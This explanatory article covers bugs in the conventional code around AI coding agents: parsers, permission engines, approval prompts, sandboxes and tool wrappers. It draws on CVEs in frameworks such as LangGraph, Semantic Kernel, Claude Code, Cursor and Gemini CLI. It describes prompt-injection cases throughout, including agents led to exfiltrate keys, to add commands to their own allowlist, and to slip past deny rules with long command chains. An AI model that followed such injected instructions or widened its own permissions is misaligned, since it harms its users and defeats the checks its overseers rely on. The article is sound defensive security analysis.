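# Bugs in the non-neural parts of AI safety systems

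## What are the non-neural parts of an AI safety system?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or send an email on its own. To let it act, developers write an ordinary program, called a harness, that gives the model text and carries out the requests in its output. The model and harness together are called an agent. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents that write and run software on a programmer's machine.

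Developers control an agent partly through its neural network, for example by training it to refuse harmful requests. The non-neural parts of the safety system are conventional code that compares a requested action with a list of rules, asks a person for permission, limits the files a command can reach, or records what happened. Like all software, this code has bugs, and a bug can undo a safety measure even when the model behaves well.

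*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding harnesses and describes each in terms of the same seven subsystems: the loop that alternates between the model and its actions, the connection to the model, the tools, the memory, the safety and permission controls, the coordination of multiple agents, and support for extensions. The smallest harness covers all seven in about 100 lines of Python, while Codex has about 1.1 million lines. The smallest harness's safety controls consist of limits on cost and on the number of steps.

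### The path of one tool call

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The agent repairs it, which leaves a temporary file of test output in the project folder, and then deletes that file. Nobody is attacking anything. The deletion still passes through seven pieces of software, and the design relies on each for something different. (Products differ in the order and in the names.)

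The first part is the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex builds its prompt from a list of items, each with a role that determines how much weight the model should give it. In decreasing order of weight, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. The model then returns either a final message or a request for a tool call. For the deletion, it would return reasoning followed by a structured request that names the shell tool, the command and the folder to run it in. This reasoning, called the chain of thought, is what a model writes before it answers or acts, and developers can monitor it for signs of a bad plan. The design relies on the harness to label every piece of text with its true source and to act only on what the model requested.

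The command is a string of characters, and a parser must identify the program, options and file it specifies. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code splits a chained command into its pieces and requires permission for each one. It also strips certain prefixes, such as a time limit, so that a rule about the underlying program still applies. If it cannot fully parse a command, it asks the user. The parser must interpret the command the same way as the shell, the program that will run it.

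Next, the policy engine decides whether to allow the action, refuse it or send it to a person. Its rules may form an allowlist, which permits only the actions it names, or a denylist, which refuses only the actions it names. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, a call goes through up to six checks in a fixed order: custom scripts, deny rules, ask rules, the session's permission mode, allow rules and, if none of these settles the matter, a request for an outside decision. A broad deny rule therefore overrides a narrow allow rule. The temporary file is deleted at once in a mode that accepts file edits, but in the default mode someone has to approve the deletion if no rule covers it. The harness runs all these checks, so telling the model in its prompt not to delete things changes what the model tries to do but not what the harness permits.

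The approval prompt shows the programmer the command and offers a few answers, typically "yes", "no", and "yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form". The design depends on the prompt showing what will really happen and saving no permission broader than the one the programmer read. A second model can take the programmer's place. In Codex's auto-review mode, which OpenAI (2026) uses internally, a separate agent receives the planned action and recent context and can approve low-risk actions. *Tether* (2026), which proposes a way to monitor agents that work in a terminal, reports that many production harnesses have a second model review commands before they run.

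The tool wrapper turns the approved request into a real call, and it must run only the approved action. It starts the shell in the right folder, passes it the command, collects the output and returns it to the harness. The harness then adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

The command runs inside a sandbox, an environment meant to limit which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex has no network access by default and that the operating system typically confines its local commands to the current workspace. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. It then lets commands write to the project folder and a temporary directory, so this deletion succeeds, while one elsewhere on the disk normally fails even if the parser and policy engine both got it wrong. If the sandbox cannot start, for example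 because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it, according to Anthropic's documentation. Engineers call this failing open, which means letting actions through when a safety check breaks. A setting makes the program exit instead, which is called failing closed.

The last part is the log. Codex can export records of user prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked network connections. OpenAI notes that ordinary security logs record that a process started or a file changed, but not why. A broken log could prevent anyone from finding out about a bad deletion, though it would not let the deletion through.

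### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base (TCB) is the set of all components whose failure can break a system's security guarantee. "Trusted" means that the system depends on these components, whether or not they are trustworthy.

Which parts belong to the base depends on the guarantee. One guarantee might be that shell commands will delete nothing outside the project folder. If the sandbox is on and allows no exceptions, a parser error cannot break this guarantee, so the base is only the sandbox, its settings, the code that starts it and the operating system underneath. It is harder to guarantee that the agent will delete nothing without the programmer's consent. The sandbox treats all deletions inside the folder alike, so this guarantee depends on the parser, the policy engine, the prompt and the wrapper.

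*PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting the stored memory of agents, lists its non-neural parts. They include the interpreter, the parser, the code that displays text to the user, the audit log, and a channel that distinguishes text the user typed from text the user pasted or a tool returned. That channel is easy to overlook, but if it labels a pasted paragraph as typed, every later check treats someone else's words as the user's own.

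### Anderson's test

The classic test for a component that guards access comes from the US Air Force, which in the early 1970s needed people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the conclusions of an expert panel. The panel worried most about malicious users who have legitimate access and can run their own programs, a threat that keeping outsiders away from the computer does not address.

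Prompt injection can put an agent in the malicious user's position. An attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a comment in a code file, and the model follows them. Filtering out all instructions from such material would not work, because agents need some of them. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool's documentation, which is useful only if it changes what the agent does. The paper distinguishes injections by where the text came from and how far it changes the task. After a successful injection, the attacker acts through a program that already has the user's permissions.

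Anderson's answer to the malicious user was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access against a policy. One can picture the policy as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations in the cells. For the temporary file, the agent's row and the file's column must meet in a cell that contains "delete". Anderson required three things of the mechanism:

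- It must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can alter it can switch it off.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs escape the check, they become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

Anderson applied the test to GCOS III, an operating system in use at the time, and found that it failed every part of it. Its memory checks stopped applying whenever the system's own code ran on a user's behalf, it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and teams hired to break in had succeeded.

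The permission check on the temporary file is not much better. Claude Code saves lasting approvals for shell commands in a settings file, normally in the repository the agent is working on. The program gives that location extra protection, but one of its modes skips the prompt even there. Anthropic also warns that if a user turns off the sandbox's file restrictions while commands run without prompts, a command can rewrite settings and give itself more access on the next run. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a similar attack that worked on Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent, in which an injection led the agent to add commands to its own allowlist. They recommend preventing agents from changing such files.

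The policy engine is not always invoked, because it examines only what the model requests. It examined the deletion because the model requested a deletion. If the model had instead asked to run the project's test script, and the script had deleted the file, the engine would have examined only the request to run the script. *Kairos* (2026), which proposes a monitor at the level of input and output, argues more generally that monitors placed where the harness dispatches tools cover only the actions an agent declares. Anthropic acknowledges this gap for rules about shell commands and directs users who need a firm limit to the sandbox. The sandbox covers the script, because the operating system restricts every process the command starts. But Claude Code's built-in file tools run outside the sandbox, and Bolin notes that Codex leaves tools from outside servers to enforce their own guardrails.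 By Anderson's reasoning, every such tool becomes part of the trusted base.

Codex's 1.1 million lines are not directly comparable with the system that Anderson rejected at 300,000 instructions. Lines and machine instructions are different units, and the count by Barbaste and colleagues covers the whole program, including plugins and a voice interface. A fair comparison would count only the trusted part, which someone would first have to identify. *Agenra* (2026) defines that part explicitly by placing authorisation decisions in a core whose properties its developers proved in advance. Much outside the core must still be taken on trust, including the Python code that carries calls to it, the external tools, and the people who approve requests. The core can check that an approval exists, but not that the reviewer judged correctly.

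### Four labels for causes

A flaw found in this kind of software may receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a public label that lets everyone refer to the same vulnerability. Many entries also carry a CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) score, which rates severity from 0 to 10 based on factors such as how easily an attacker can reach the flaw and how much damage could follow. Flaws that allow remote code execution, which lets an outsider run programs of their choice on someone else's machine, tend to score near the top. The basic score does not measure how many people a flaw has harmed.

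Four labels are useful for describing what was to blame, which can't be determined from the identifier or the score. The temporary file can illustrate all four.

| Label | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Software defect | Code does not do what its designers intended | The file's name contains a space. The parser splits the name in two, and the wrapper deletes a different file. |
| Boundary error | Code works as written but protects the wrong line, through its design or configuration | An administrator allows deletions throughout the home folder, and the agent deletes a file from another project. |
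| Human decision | A person with accurate information approves an action or turns off a check | The prompt correctly shows that the command will delete a folder of results. The programmer clicks yes without reading. |
| Model behaviour | The model requests something its user did not want | The model mistakes a source file for test output and requests its deletion. |

People can cause the problems in more than one row of this table. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that humans can weaken a system as users, administrators and developers. The labels sort these weaknesses by what needs repair, so a developer's coding mistake is a software defect and an administrator's overly permissive rule is a boundary error. An unsafe default is also a boundary error if the developers chose it on purpose. Claude Code's designers, for example, intended it to continue when it has no sandbox, even though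 a user may have been counting on one.

One failure can need several labels. CVE-2025-55284 concerns a version of Claude Code that asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but let one network diagnostic command run without approval. Instructions hidden in a code file could lead the agent to read secret keys and send them out with that command. The model followed an attacker's instructions ("model behaviour"), and the list of commands allowed without approval was too broad ("boundary error"). Security researchers call such a flaw an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability if an attacker can exploit it only when a language model takes part. In another case, a malicious support ticket made the code editor Cursor leak secrets, but only where a developer had already switched off the approval step. That failure needs both the "human decision" and "model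 behaviour" labels. A tally of causes can therefore exceed the number of failures.

### A trusted base that is partly probabilistic

Security engineers traditionally build a trusted base from parts that behave the same way every time. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of the NX bit, a hardware marker that always stops a processor from executing anything stored in a given region of memory. Training a model never to do something gives a weaker assurance, which holds with some probability and varies with the input. If a system's safety depends on that training, the model is part of the trusted base, which is therefore partly probabilistic.

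The paper gives the example of a monitor that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time. If attempts are independent and the monitor stops each with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − *pⁿ*. At 99%, that chance passes one half at the 69th attempt. Real attackers can do better than independent attempts, because a model's continuous internal representations let them search systematically for inputs that look harmless and get through. No one can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy, and the paper calls provable defences built on one "challenging—perhaps impossible".

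This argument fits awkwardly with the same paper's definition of the TCB as the part an attacker cannot influence, since a model that reads an attacker's text plainly fails that definition. It would be more exact to say that designers have given the model a job that only a trusted component should hold. Sometimes they can avoid doing so. For example, they can rely on the sandbox alone to stop commands from deleting anything outside the project folder, but they need the model's judgement to limit deletions to files the programmer no longer needs.

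This makes the remaining deterministic code more important, because only that code can set a hard limit on what a misled model does. The code also has to withstand more attacks. If one hostile instruction in a hundred gets past the model, the parser, the policy engine and the sandbox will routinely receive hostile requests, which can trigger bugs that no honest user would ever stumble on.

Deterministic code cannot do the whole job. Whether an action is authorised often depends on where a request came from and what the user intended, and *Kairos* argues that a monitor limited to yes or no must therefore err towards refusing legitimate work or letting attacks through. Deterministic code can also be wrong, and a faulty check fails on the same input every time, so an attacker who finds that input can use it reliably. But a developer can reproduce the fault, fix it and confirm that the input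 no longer works, whereas retraining a model only changes the probability of failure.

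## How do bugs in interpreters and tool wrappers turn text into unintended actions?

Every action an agent takes begins with a program reading a string. The program often passes that string to a more powerful component: an interpreter that evaluates it as code, a database that runs it as a query, a loader that rebuilds saved objects from it, or an operating system that starts the program it names. Whoever wrote the string may then be able to choose what that component does, not just what it works on.

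An early example is CVE-2023-29374 in LangChain, a library for building applications on language models. One component answered arithmetic questions by having a model translate them into Python and then running the code. In versions up to 0.0.131, nothing limited that code to arithmetic, so anyone who could steer the model's answer could run code on the machine. Similar bugs were still turning up in agent frameworks three years later.

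### How data becomes an instruction

Suppose a library gives an agent a tool for searching its catalogue. The programmer has written a query that finds every book whose author is '...', leaving a gap for the name. When a reader asks for books by some author, the model puts the name into a tool request, and the tool wrapper pastes it into the gap and sends the completed query to the database.

The database receives a single string, with no record of which characters came from the programmer and which from the reader. It uses punctuation to parse the string, so it treats the next quotation mark as the end of the name. If a reader searches for an author called O'Brien, the apostrophe ends the name after one letter, the database tries to parse the rest as part of the command, and the search fails with an error. An attacker can end the name early on purpose and follow it with text that works as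 a command.

The wrapper builds a string *a* + *s* + *b*, where the programmer wrote *a* and *b* and the reader supplied *s*. The programmer assumes that *s* is always a single value inside the query and never changes the query's structure. The bug is that some strings do change it. A filter that looks for suspicious words in *s* makes such strings harder to find, but to be sure that none remain, its author would have to anticipate everything the database accepts. The standard repair is a parameterised query, which sends the template and *s* separately, so the database never parses *s* and the assumption always holds.

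A model placed between the reader and the wrapper can pass the reader's text along unchanged, so adding one doesn't remove the problem. It may make the problem easier to overlook, because the text now arrives as a request with named fields that appears to come from the developer's own system. Microsoft (2026) reports two flaws that its researchers found in the company's own agent framework, and advises developers to treat any tool parameter the model can influence as attacker-controlled.

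Parameterised queries don't help when a tool is meant to run code that the model writes, as LangChain's arithmetic component was, because the whole string is an instruction. The developer can only restrict the language that the tool accepts or confine the process that runs the code.

### A hotel search that ran code

The framework in Microsoft's report is Semantic Kernel, an open-source toolkit for connecting models to tools. To demonstrate the first flaw, CVE-2026-26030, the researchers built an agent that finds hotels. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls a search tool with the city's name. Using an in-memory "vector store", the framework filters the records by city and then ranks the matches by similarity of meaning. In the default configuration, it filtered the records by pasting the city's name into the text of a small Python function and evaluating that text.

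The framework's developers had built three defences against this danger. A validator parsed the text and rejected anything but a single short function. It then searched the function for names on a denylist. Finally, Python ran the function with its usual built-in functions removed. The researchers got past all three defences with code that fitted inside one short function, used names missing from the denylist, and reached the operating system without the built-in functions. Microsoft concludes that denylists are inherently fragile in a language as flexible as Python, which offers many ways to do the same thing.

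Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26030* rates the flaw's severity at 9.9 out of 10, but lists no known exploitation and rates exploitation as unlikely. Only applications that use the in-memory store with its default filter are vulnerable. The vendor advises against using that store in production, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026).

Version 1.39.4 of the Python package fixed the flaw with four restrictions. The validator now permits only listed kinds of syntax, such as comparisons and arithmetic, and only listed functions. It also blocks certain dangerous attributes and rejects every bare name except the function's own parameter. The allowlists matter most because they make attacks that nobody anticipated fail by default.

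The repair blocks access to the machine through the search box, but none of the four restrictions, as Microsoft describes them, ensures that the city name is treated only as data. The framework still builds code out of text, and because that code can contain comparisons and logical operators, a crafted city name could presumably change which hotels match.

The attack needs a model because the model supplies the city. Whether the model misbehaved depends on who the attacker is. If the attacker is the person typing to the hotel agent, the model does what its user asked, and only the label "software defect" applies. If the attacker hid the text in a web page that the agent read on someone else's behalf, "model behaviour" applies too. Microsoft blames the design of the framework and its tools, and says the model worked as intended.

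### A file-transfer function exposed by mistake

Semantic Kernel's second flaw, CVE-2026-25592, did not involve evaluating text. The framework has a plugin that lets an agent run Python in an isolated sandbox in Microsoft's cloud. The plugin includes helper functions for moving files in and out of the sandbox, and these run outside it, on the machine that hosts the agent.

In the version for .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, someone had accidentally marked the download helper as a tool the model could call. The model could then choose where on the host to save the file, and nothing checked the location. Even though the sandbox worked correctly, an attacker who could inject instructions could have the agent write a script inside it, where the script was harmless, and then copy the script to a host folder whose contents run when the user next signs in.

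*PYSEC-2026-531* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source packages, gives a severity of 9.9 and lists the fixed versions as 1.71.0 for .NET and 1.39.3 for Python. Microsoft names only the .NET versions as vulnerable to the file-writing attack, but says the upload helper had the reverse problem in both languages. The helper accepted any path on the host, so an injected instruction could copy secret keys into the sandbox.

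Microsoft's main fix was to delete the marker, so the model can no longer call the download function and the attack fails whatever file path an attacker chooses. For developers whose own code calls the function, Microsoft also added a check that compares the path with a list of permitted folders, and it added similar opt-in checks for uploads. A path check alone would have left the model with a tool it was never meant to have, and any future bug in the check could have made the tool exploitable again. Microsoft could remove this tool because no agent was supposed to depend on it, but agents do depend on tools such as a hotel search.

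### Saved state that could call functions

LangGraph, an agent framework that extends LangChain, saves a "checkpoint" of an agent's state at each step so that the agent can resume where it stopped. *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026) showed how an outsider could combine two flaws in the checkpoint storage to run programs on the server. The attacker sends a request to an ordinary web service without involving a model, and the same bugs could occur in software unrelated to AI.

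The first flaw, CVE-2025-67644, resembles the one in the library catalogue. An application can search old checkpoints with a filter of field names and values, such as "user" and "alice". LangGraph's code for SQLite, a small database program, sent the values separately from the query, as it should, but pasted the field names into it. Outsiders could therefore rewrite the query, but only if the application let them choose the field names. OSV's *GHSA-9rwj-6rc7-p77c* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 7.3 and lists every version of the SQLite package before 3.0.1 as vulnerable.

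The second flaw, CVE-2026-28277, is in the code that turns a saved checkpoint back into Python objects, a process called deserialisation. LangGraph's developers wanted to restore more than numbers, text and lists, so they allowed the saved data to include the name of a Python function and an argument, and the loader called that function. Anyone who could write the saved data could therefore choose which function the program ran.

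In Porat's attack, the rewritten query makes the database return an extra row that was never stored, with the attacker's data in place of a checkpoint. The loader deserialises this data like any other checkpoint and calls the function named in the data.

LangGraph's developers considered the loader flaw less serious. In their advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026), they wrote that an attacker would need to be able to change stored checkpoints, which in most deployments "already implies a serious incident", and that they knew of no practical way to exploit the flaw in existing deployments. Porat's attack does not need that access, because the forged row exists only in the result the database returns. But the developers' view was reasonable for up-to-date systems, because they had repaired the first flaw three months before publishing the advisory in March 2026, and Porat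 agrees that this repair breaks the attack.

The severity scores are a poor guide here. GitLab's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026) rates the loader at 6.8, so a team that looked at each score separately would have seen one high and one medium problem, although the two together gave an outsider control of the server. Few applications may have been open to the attack, however. The vendor's hosted service was not vulnerable, and a team that hosted LangGraph itself was exposed only if it let outsiders choose the filter's field names. (A similar flaw, CVE-2026-27022, affected LangGraph's package for the Redis database before version 1.0.2.) According to the advisory on the first flaw, users who can choose field names probably have legitimate access to the checkpoint database already. That may be true, but permission to search a database is much more limited than permission to run programs on the server.

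The loader's underlying problem remains in the default configuration. LangGraph 1.0.10, the fix listed in the advisory, introduced a strict mode that restores only types on an allowlist. Unless the developer turns it on, the loader still restores unregistered types and only logs a warning. According to LangChain's *langgraph-checkpoint 4.3.2* (2026), the documentation for a November 14, 2026 release, the default still allows any Python type, and new applications should switch to the restricted setting.

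Compatibility is one obstacle to making strict mode the default. In a feature request on LangChain's forum, *Wire allowed_msgpack_modules in langgraph.json*, a developer connecting LangGraph to products of the automation company UiPath wanted to register a few of UiPath's own types. But supplying any list turns on strict mode, and all unlisted types then come back as plain dictionaries, including types that UiPath's customers had defined.

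LangGraph can also load checkpoints from JSON, and that loader has needed two repairs. OSV's *GHSA-wwqv-p2pp-99h5* describes the first, an allowlist of types introduced in version 3.0.0 of the checkpoint package. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2573* (2026) describes another flaw of the same kind, with a severity of 6.8, which version 4.1.1 fixed by deleting some of the loader's ways of rebuilding objects. LangGraph no longer used these when saving. This repair comes closer to removing the cause than the allowlist, with the small drawback that some checkpoints from before October 2025 now load as raw data.

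### Repeated repairs to one evaluator

Langroid, another Python framework, has an agent that answers questions about tables. The model writes an expression for pandas, a Python library for handling tables, and the agent evaluates it. An attacker therefore has to influence what the model writes, which the tool is designed to run.

The developers knew early on that this was risky. Version 0.1.234 limited the agent to a single expression "for safety", according to a changelog reproduced by the security company Safety. But a single Python expression can still do a lot, and three rounds of vulnerabilities followed.

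| Published | Identifier | What went wrong | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | CVE-2025-46724 and CVE-2025-46725 | The table agent and a document-search agent evaluated expressions without filtering out dangerous ones | 0.53.15 |
| February 2026 | CVE-2026-25481 | Attackers could get past the new filter | 0.59.32 |
| July 2026 | CVE-2026-54769 | With the filter switched off, the remaining restriction did not work | 0.65.2 |

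The filter that Langroid added in 2025 checks an expression's structure and rejects operations it does not permit. OSV's *CVE-2025-46725* (2025), which rates the document-search flaw at 8.1, describes the fix as a measure against "the most common attack vectors", but less common ones remained. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25481* (2026), one of the filter's helper functions returned "false" for invalid input when it should have raised an error, so the check failed open. The filter also left dangerous attributes accessible.

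The July 2026 flaw affects only developers who turn on the full_eval option. Langroid's *Code Injection Protection with full_eval Flag* explains that the option is off by default, is meant for "trusted environments", and removes the filter when turned on. The code then relied on a cruder restriction, giving Python an empty list of local names. But Python also consults a list of global names, and adds its built-in functions to that list unless the programmer prevents it, so the expression could still reach the operating system. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54769* (2026) calls this a sandbox escape and rates it 10, the maximum.

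CVE-2026-54769 and CVE-2025-46725 involve different coding mistakes but stem from the same design, which remained after each repair. In both cases, the program evaluates model-written text as Python with the full permissions of the host program. The 2025 code had no filter, whereas the 2026 flaw required the developer to switch the filter off, after which a second barrier failed. Both flaws affect the code that searches stored documents, and the table agent was also affected in both years.

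The 2026 flaw can reasonably be called a flaw, even though the documentation warned that the option removed protection. A developer who turned it on for a public chatbot made a poor decision, but "trusted environment" is ambiguous for an agent. A company may trust all its employees and still load a table containing a stranger's text, from which the model could pick up instructions. The empty list of names suggests that someone expected it to protect such users, so its failure is also a software defect.

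If version 0.65.2 only removes the built-in functions, it won't contain hostile code. Semantic Kernel's developers had already removed them, and the attack by Microsoft's researchers worked without them. A lasting repair would replace Python with a small language for table operations or move the evaluation into a separate, confined process.

### A local connection that could start any program

AutoGen Studio is a prototyping interface for AutoGen, Microsoft Research's framework for systems of several agents. It runs as a small web server on the developer's own computer. To connect agents to tools, it uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections, and starts the tool's program on request. Microsoft (2026) found that a hostile web page could make the server start any program, provided that a browsing agent on the same computer opened the page. Three weaknesses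 made this possible:

- The server accepted connections only from pages that appeared to come from the local computer. According to Microsoft, this stops a hostile page in a person's browser but not one in the agent's browser, because the agent runs locally.
- The login check skipped MCP connections, because its designers expected the code that handled those connections to do its own check. That code never did, so turning on logins gave no protection.
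- The connection request contained the command for starting the tool, and the server ran it without checking that it named an approved tool.

Microsoft's explanation of the first weakness is incomplete. Browsers normally report which site a page came from, whatever computer they run on, and it is unclear why the agent's browser would not. The company's demonstration still worked. On Microsoft's account, the rule is a boundary error because it did what its designers intended but treated everything on the local computer as trusted. The missing login check is a software defect.

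Microsoft's report gives the flaw no CVE identifier or severity score, and the flaw reached few people. Two pre-release builds on PyPI, the public index from which most Python users install packages, contained the vulnerable code (The Hacker News, 2026), although Microsoft says it never appeared in a release there. These builds were 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2. The stable version, 0.4.2.2, which a normal installation fetches, did not contain it. The flaw therefore affected people who had chosen a pre-release or built the program from its source code before the repair.

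The model plays very little part in this attack. In the demonstration, a user asks an agent to summarise a web page, and the agent opens it. A script in the page then carries out the attack, whether or not the model reads or obeys anything there. Training the model to ignore hidden instructions would not help, and Microsoft notes that its prompt injection filter does not intercept such scripts. The filter could help only earlier, if the attacker used an injection to send the agent to the page.

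The developers fixed the second and third weaknesses in AutoGen Studio's main source code. MCP connections now go through the normal login check, and the server no longer takes a command from the connection request. A separate request must register the command first. The server stores it under a random identifier and refuses connections that give an unknown identifier. Together these changes stop a web page from supplying its own command, at least where the developer has turned on logins. They do not limit which programs an authorised caller can start, so Microsoft recommends that developers who build on AutoGen use an allowlist. It also advises them to run the browsing agent under a different user account or on a separate virtual machine, so that being on the same computer no longer counts as permission.

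## Why do permission rules and approval prompts let forbidden actions through?

A policy engine has to decide on a request before the computer carries it out, so it relies on a prediction of what the computer will do. If the prediction is wrong, the engine may allow an action that its rules forbid. An approval prompt based on the same prediction can lead a person to approve that action.

### From a request to a decision

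Suppose a programmer lets an agent run a project's tests without asking for approval, but forbids it to read a folder called "secrets". The agent then requests a command that runs the tests and prints a file from that folder. The policy engine splits the command into parts that it can check separately. It normalises each part, or rewrites it in a standard form, so that "./secrets/key" and "secrets/key" count as the same file. It then compares each part with the rules and combines the results into a single decision.

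A cautious permission engine allows a request only if its allow rules cover every action the request might cause, and refuses it if a deny rule covers any of them. Claude Code largely works this way, according to Anthropic's documentation. Every part of a chained command needs permission, and one forbidden part blocks the whole command, even if that part is inside a loop. For a symbolic link, which is a file-system entry that redirects to another file or folder, an allow rule applies only if it covers both the link and its target, while a deny rule applies if it covers either.

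The engine still fails if *A*(*r*) leaves out what actually happens. Claude Code's rules for shell commands match the text the model writes, so a rule against a program can miss it when the model starts the program in a different way. Anthropic tells users that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". The computer's state can also change between the check and the action. For example, a path that led to a harmless file may now lead somewhere else, so Claude Code's file tools check the destination again when they open the file.

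The people who write the rules can make mistakes too. Claude Code accepts a rule that forbids its search tool, Grep, from searching a folder, but the rule has no effect because the program checks searches against the rules for reading. If a user puts a rule against reading "/secrets" in their personal settings, it protects a folder inside Claude Code's own settings directory, not the one in the project. Both behaviours are documented, so the resulting failures are boundary errors, but a user who had not read the documentation could easily believe the folder was safe.

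### A capital letter and a limit of fifty

The code editor Cursor protects certain files from its agent, including one that lists the tool servers it will start. Its check was case-sensitive, but file names on Windows and macOS usually are not. If the agent asked to write to a protected file but changed the case of one letter in its name, the name no longer matched the protected one, and the operating system still opened the file. Lakera, a security company that reported on the flaw, says it could let untrusted content change the files that control how projects run, which could lead to remote code execution. MITRE's *Cursor IDE* (2025), the official record for CVE-2025-59944, gives a severity of 8.1 and rates the attack as complex.

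Cursor 1.7 fixed this defect by normalising paths and ignoring case when it compares them. This is safe for a list of protected files, because on a case-sensitive file system it only protects a few extra files. The same change to an allowlist could be unsafe on such a system, because permission for one file would also cover any other file whose name differs only in case. The right way to normalise a path therefore depends on both the file system and whether the rule protects files or allows access to them.

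Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability*, which draws on leaked source code, reports that Claude Code did not check deny rules for commands with more than 50 parts. Checking every part of a very long command had frozen the interface, so Anthropic's engineers set a limit and had the program ask the user to approve anything longer. According to a comment in the code, legitimate users don't write commands that long. But a model can easily write one, and an attacker can get it to do so by putting instructions in a project file.

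Adversa tested this with a rule that forbade a particular download program. Claude Code refused to run the program when it was the only command. When the program came after 50 commands that did nothing, Claude Code offered to run the whole chain, warning that it had too many parts to check individually. Adversa calls the failure silent, which is only partly fair because Claude Code did show a warning, though the warning did not mention that a deny rule applied. The failure was worse in automated runs, where, according to Adversa, Claude Code approved such requests by itself. The outcome of an approval prompt depends on who or what answers it, so asking is neither failing open nor failing closed.

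Adversa also blames the cost of tokens, the units of text AI companies use to measure and charge for a model's work. This explanation is weak because comparing a command with a list of rules needs no language model, and Adversa itself calls the comparison cheap. A newer parser in the same source code already checked deny rules before it stopped parsing a long command, but the public version did not use it. Adversa says version 2.1.90 seems to have fixed the problem in early April 2026.

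### Rules that the software did not apply

A correct permission check can't block anything if the program skips it. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, normally requires a user to trust a folder before it loads the settings stored there. In headless mode, which runs without a person present, it trusted every folder automatically. Software projects use this mode for jobs such as reviewing code changes submitted by strangers, so a stranger could supply the settings. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), which reproduces Google's advisory, says that hostile settings could lead to remote code execution and rates the severity at 10. According to The Hacker News (2026), Novee Security, one of the two companies that alerted Google to the problem, reported that the attacker's commands ran before the agent's sandbox had started, so the sandbox could not have stopped them.

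Google's advisory also describes a bug in the Gemini CLI mode that approves tool calls automatically. In this mode, Gemini CLI ignored any allowlist of shell commands, so an administrator who had permitted one harmless command had in effect permitted them all. Google recommends a strict allowlist for jobs that sort bug reports from the public, but a project that followed this advice could still be exposed to any prompt injection in a report.

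Version 0.39.1 made headless mode require explicit trust and made the automatic mode obey the allowlist. Google warned that some existing jobs would stop loading their settings or fail silently as a result. The repair still leaves a good deal to administrators. Google tells them to set the same "trust this folder" variable whether a job handles trusted or untrusted material, and to harden the job first if the material is untrusted. An administrator who sets the variable merely to get a broken job working again could restore much of the old risk. (The flaw had no CVE identifier when Google published its advisory, but a notice from the UAE Cyber Security Council lists it as CVE-2026-12537.)

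Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat answers questions using a company's emails and documents, and administrators can exclude everything labelled "Confidential" from it. In early 2026, with no attacker involved, Copilot summarised labelled emails anyway if they were in a user's Sent Items or Drafts folder. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes a Microsoft service advisory that blamed a "code issue". The article also describes a test in which a labelled email about an invented project was sent after the fix had reached the site's own Microsoft account. When asked about the project, Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the contents. The article points out that Sent Items is an obvious folder to test, because confidential messages routinely end up there.

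Microsoft dated the problem to January 21 and issued its first alert on February 3. According to The Stack, customers had reported the problem by then, and Microsoft began deploying a patch within three hours, but on February 19 it was still waiting for the patch to reach everyone. The company told the outlet that the error had given nobody access to information they were not already authorised to see. That is plausible, since users were getting summaries of emails they had written. Microsoft's claim that its "data protection policies remained intact" is harder to accept. The policies were meant to keep labelled emails out of Copilot, and they failed to do so for two folders, even though their wording may have been intact. The model only summarised the text it received, so this was purely a software defect.

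### Two penetration tests by IBM

In a penetration test, security specialists attack a system with its owner's permission, which can reveal how several weaknesses combine. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two such tests that their team at IBM Research carried out on proprietary products in 2025. They wanted to know whether companies with stricter coding standards and formal reviews avoid the weaknesses already known from open-source agents.

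One product was an assistant for GitHub, a site where programmers store code and discuss bugs in threads called issues. When a developer adds a specific tag to an issue, the assistant copies the repository, looks for the bug and posts advice on how to fix it. It can also propose a code change for a developer to review. The researchers considered two kinds of attacker. A "contributor" can read the code and open issues but cannot change anything, and must wait for an owner to apply the tag. An "owner" can also change the code in their own repository, and might use the assistant to attack other people's repositories or the computers it runs on.

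The attackers in this threat model see only the assistant's output. The testers had more access, including to the application's source code, a diagram of its infrastructure and a separate copy of the assistant running outside production. They say this access only sped up their work, and that a determined attacker could have learned similar things by using the assistant.

Researchers found that a contributor to a GitHub repository could corrupt an AI assistant's advice. When an issue described an error that did not fit the code, the assistant often treated the description as correct. A false report could lead it to change its own copy of the code to match, which then influenced the fix it recommended. Contributors could also use GitHub's text formatting to hide instructions from an owner reading the issue, while the model received the full text. The assistant replied in detail even when an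 attack failed, and anyone could practise on their own repository.

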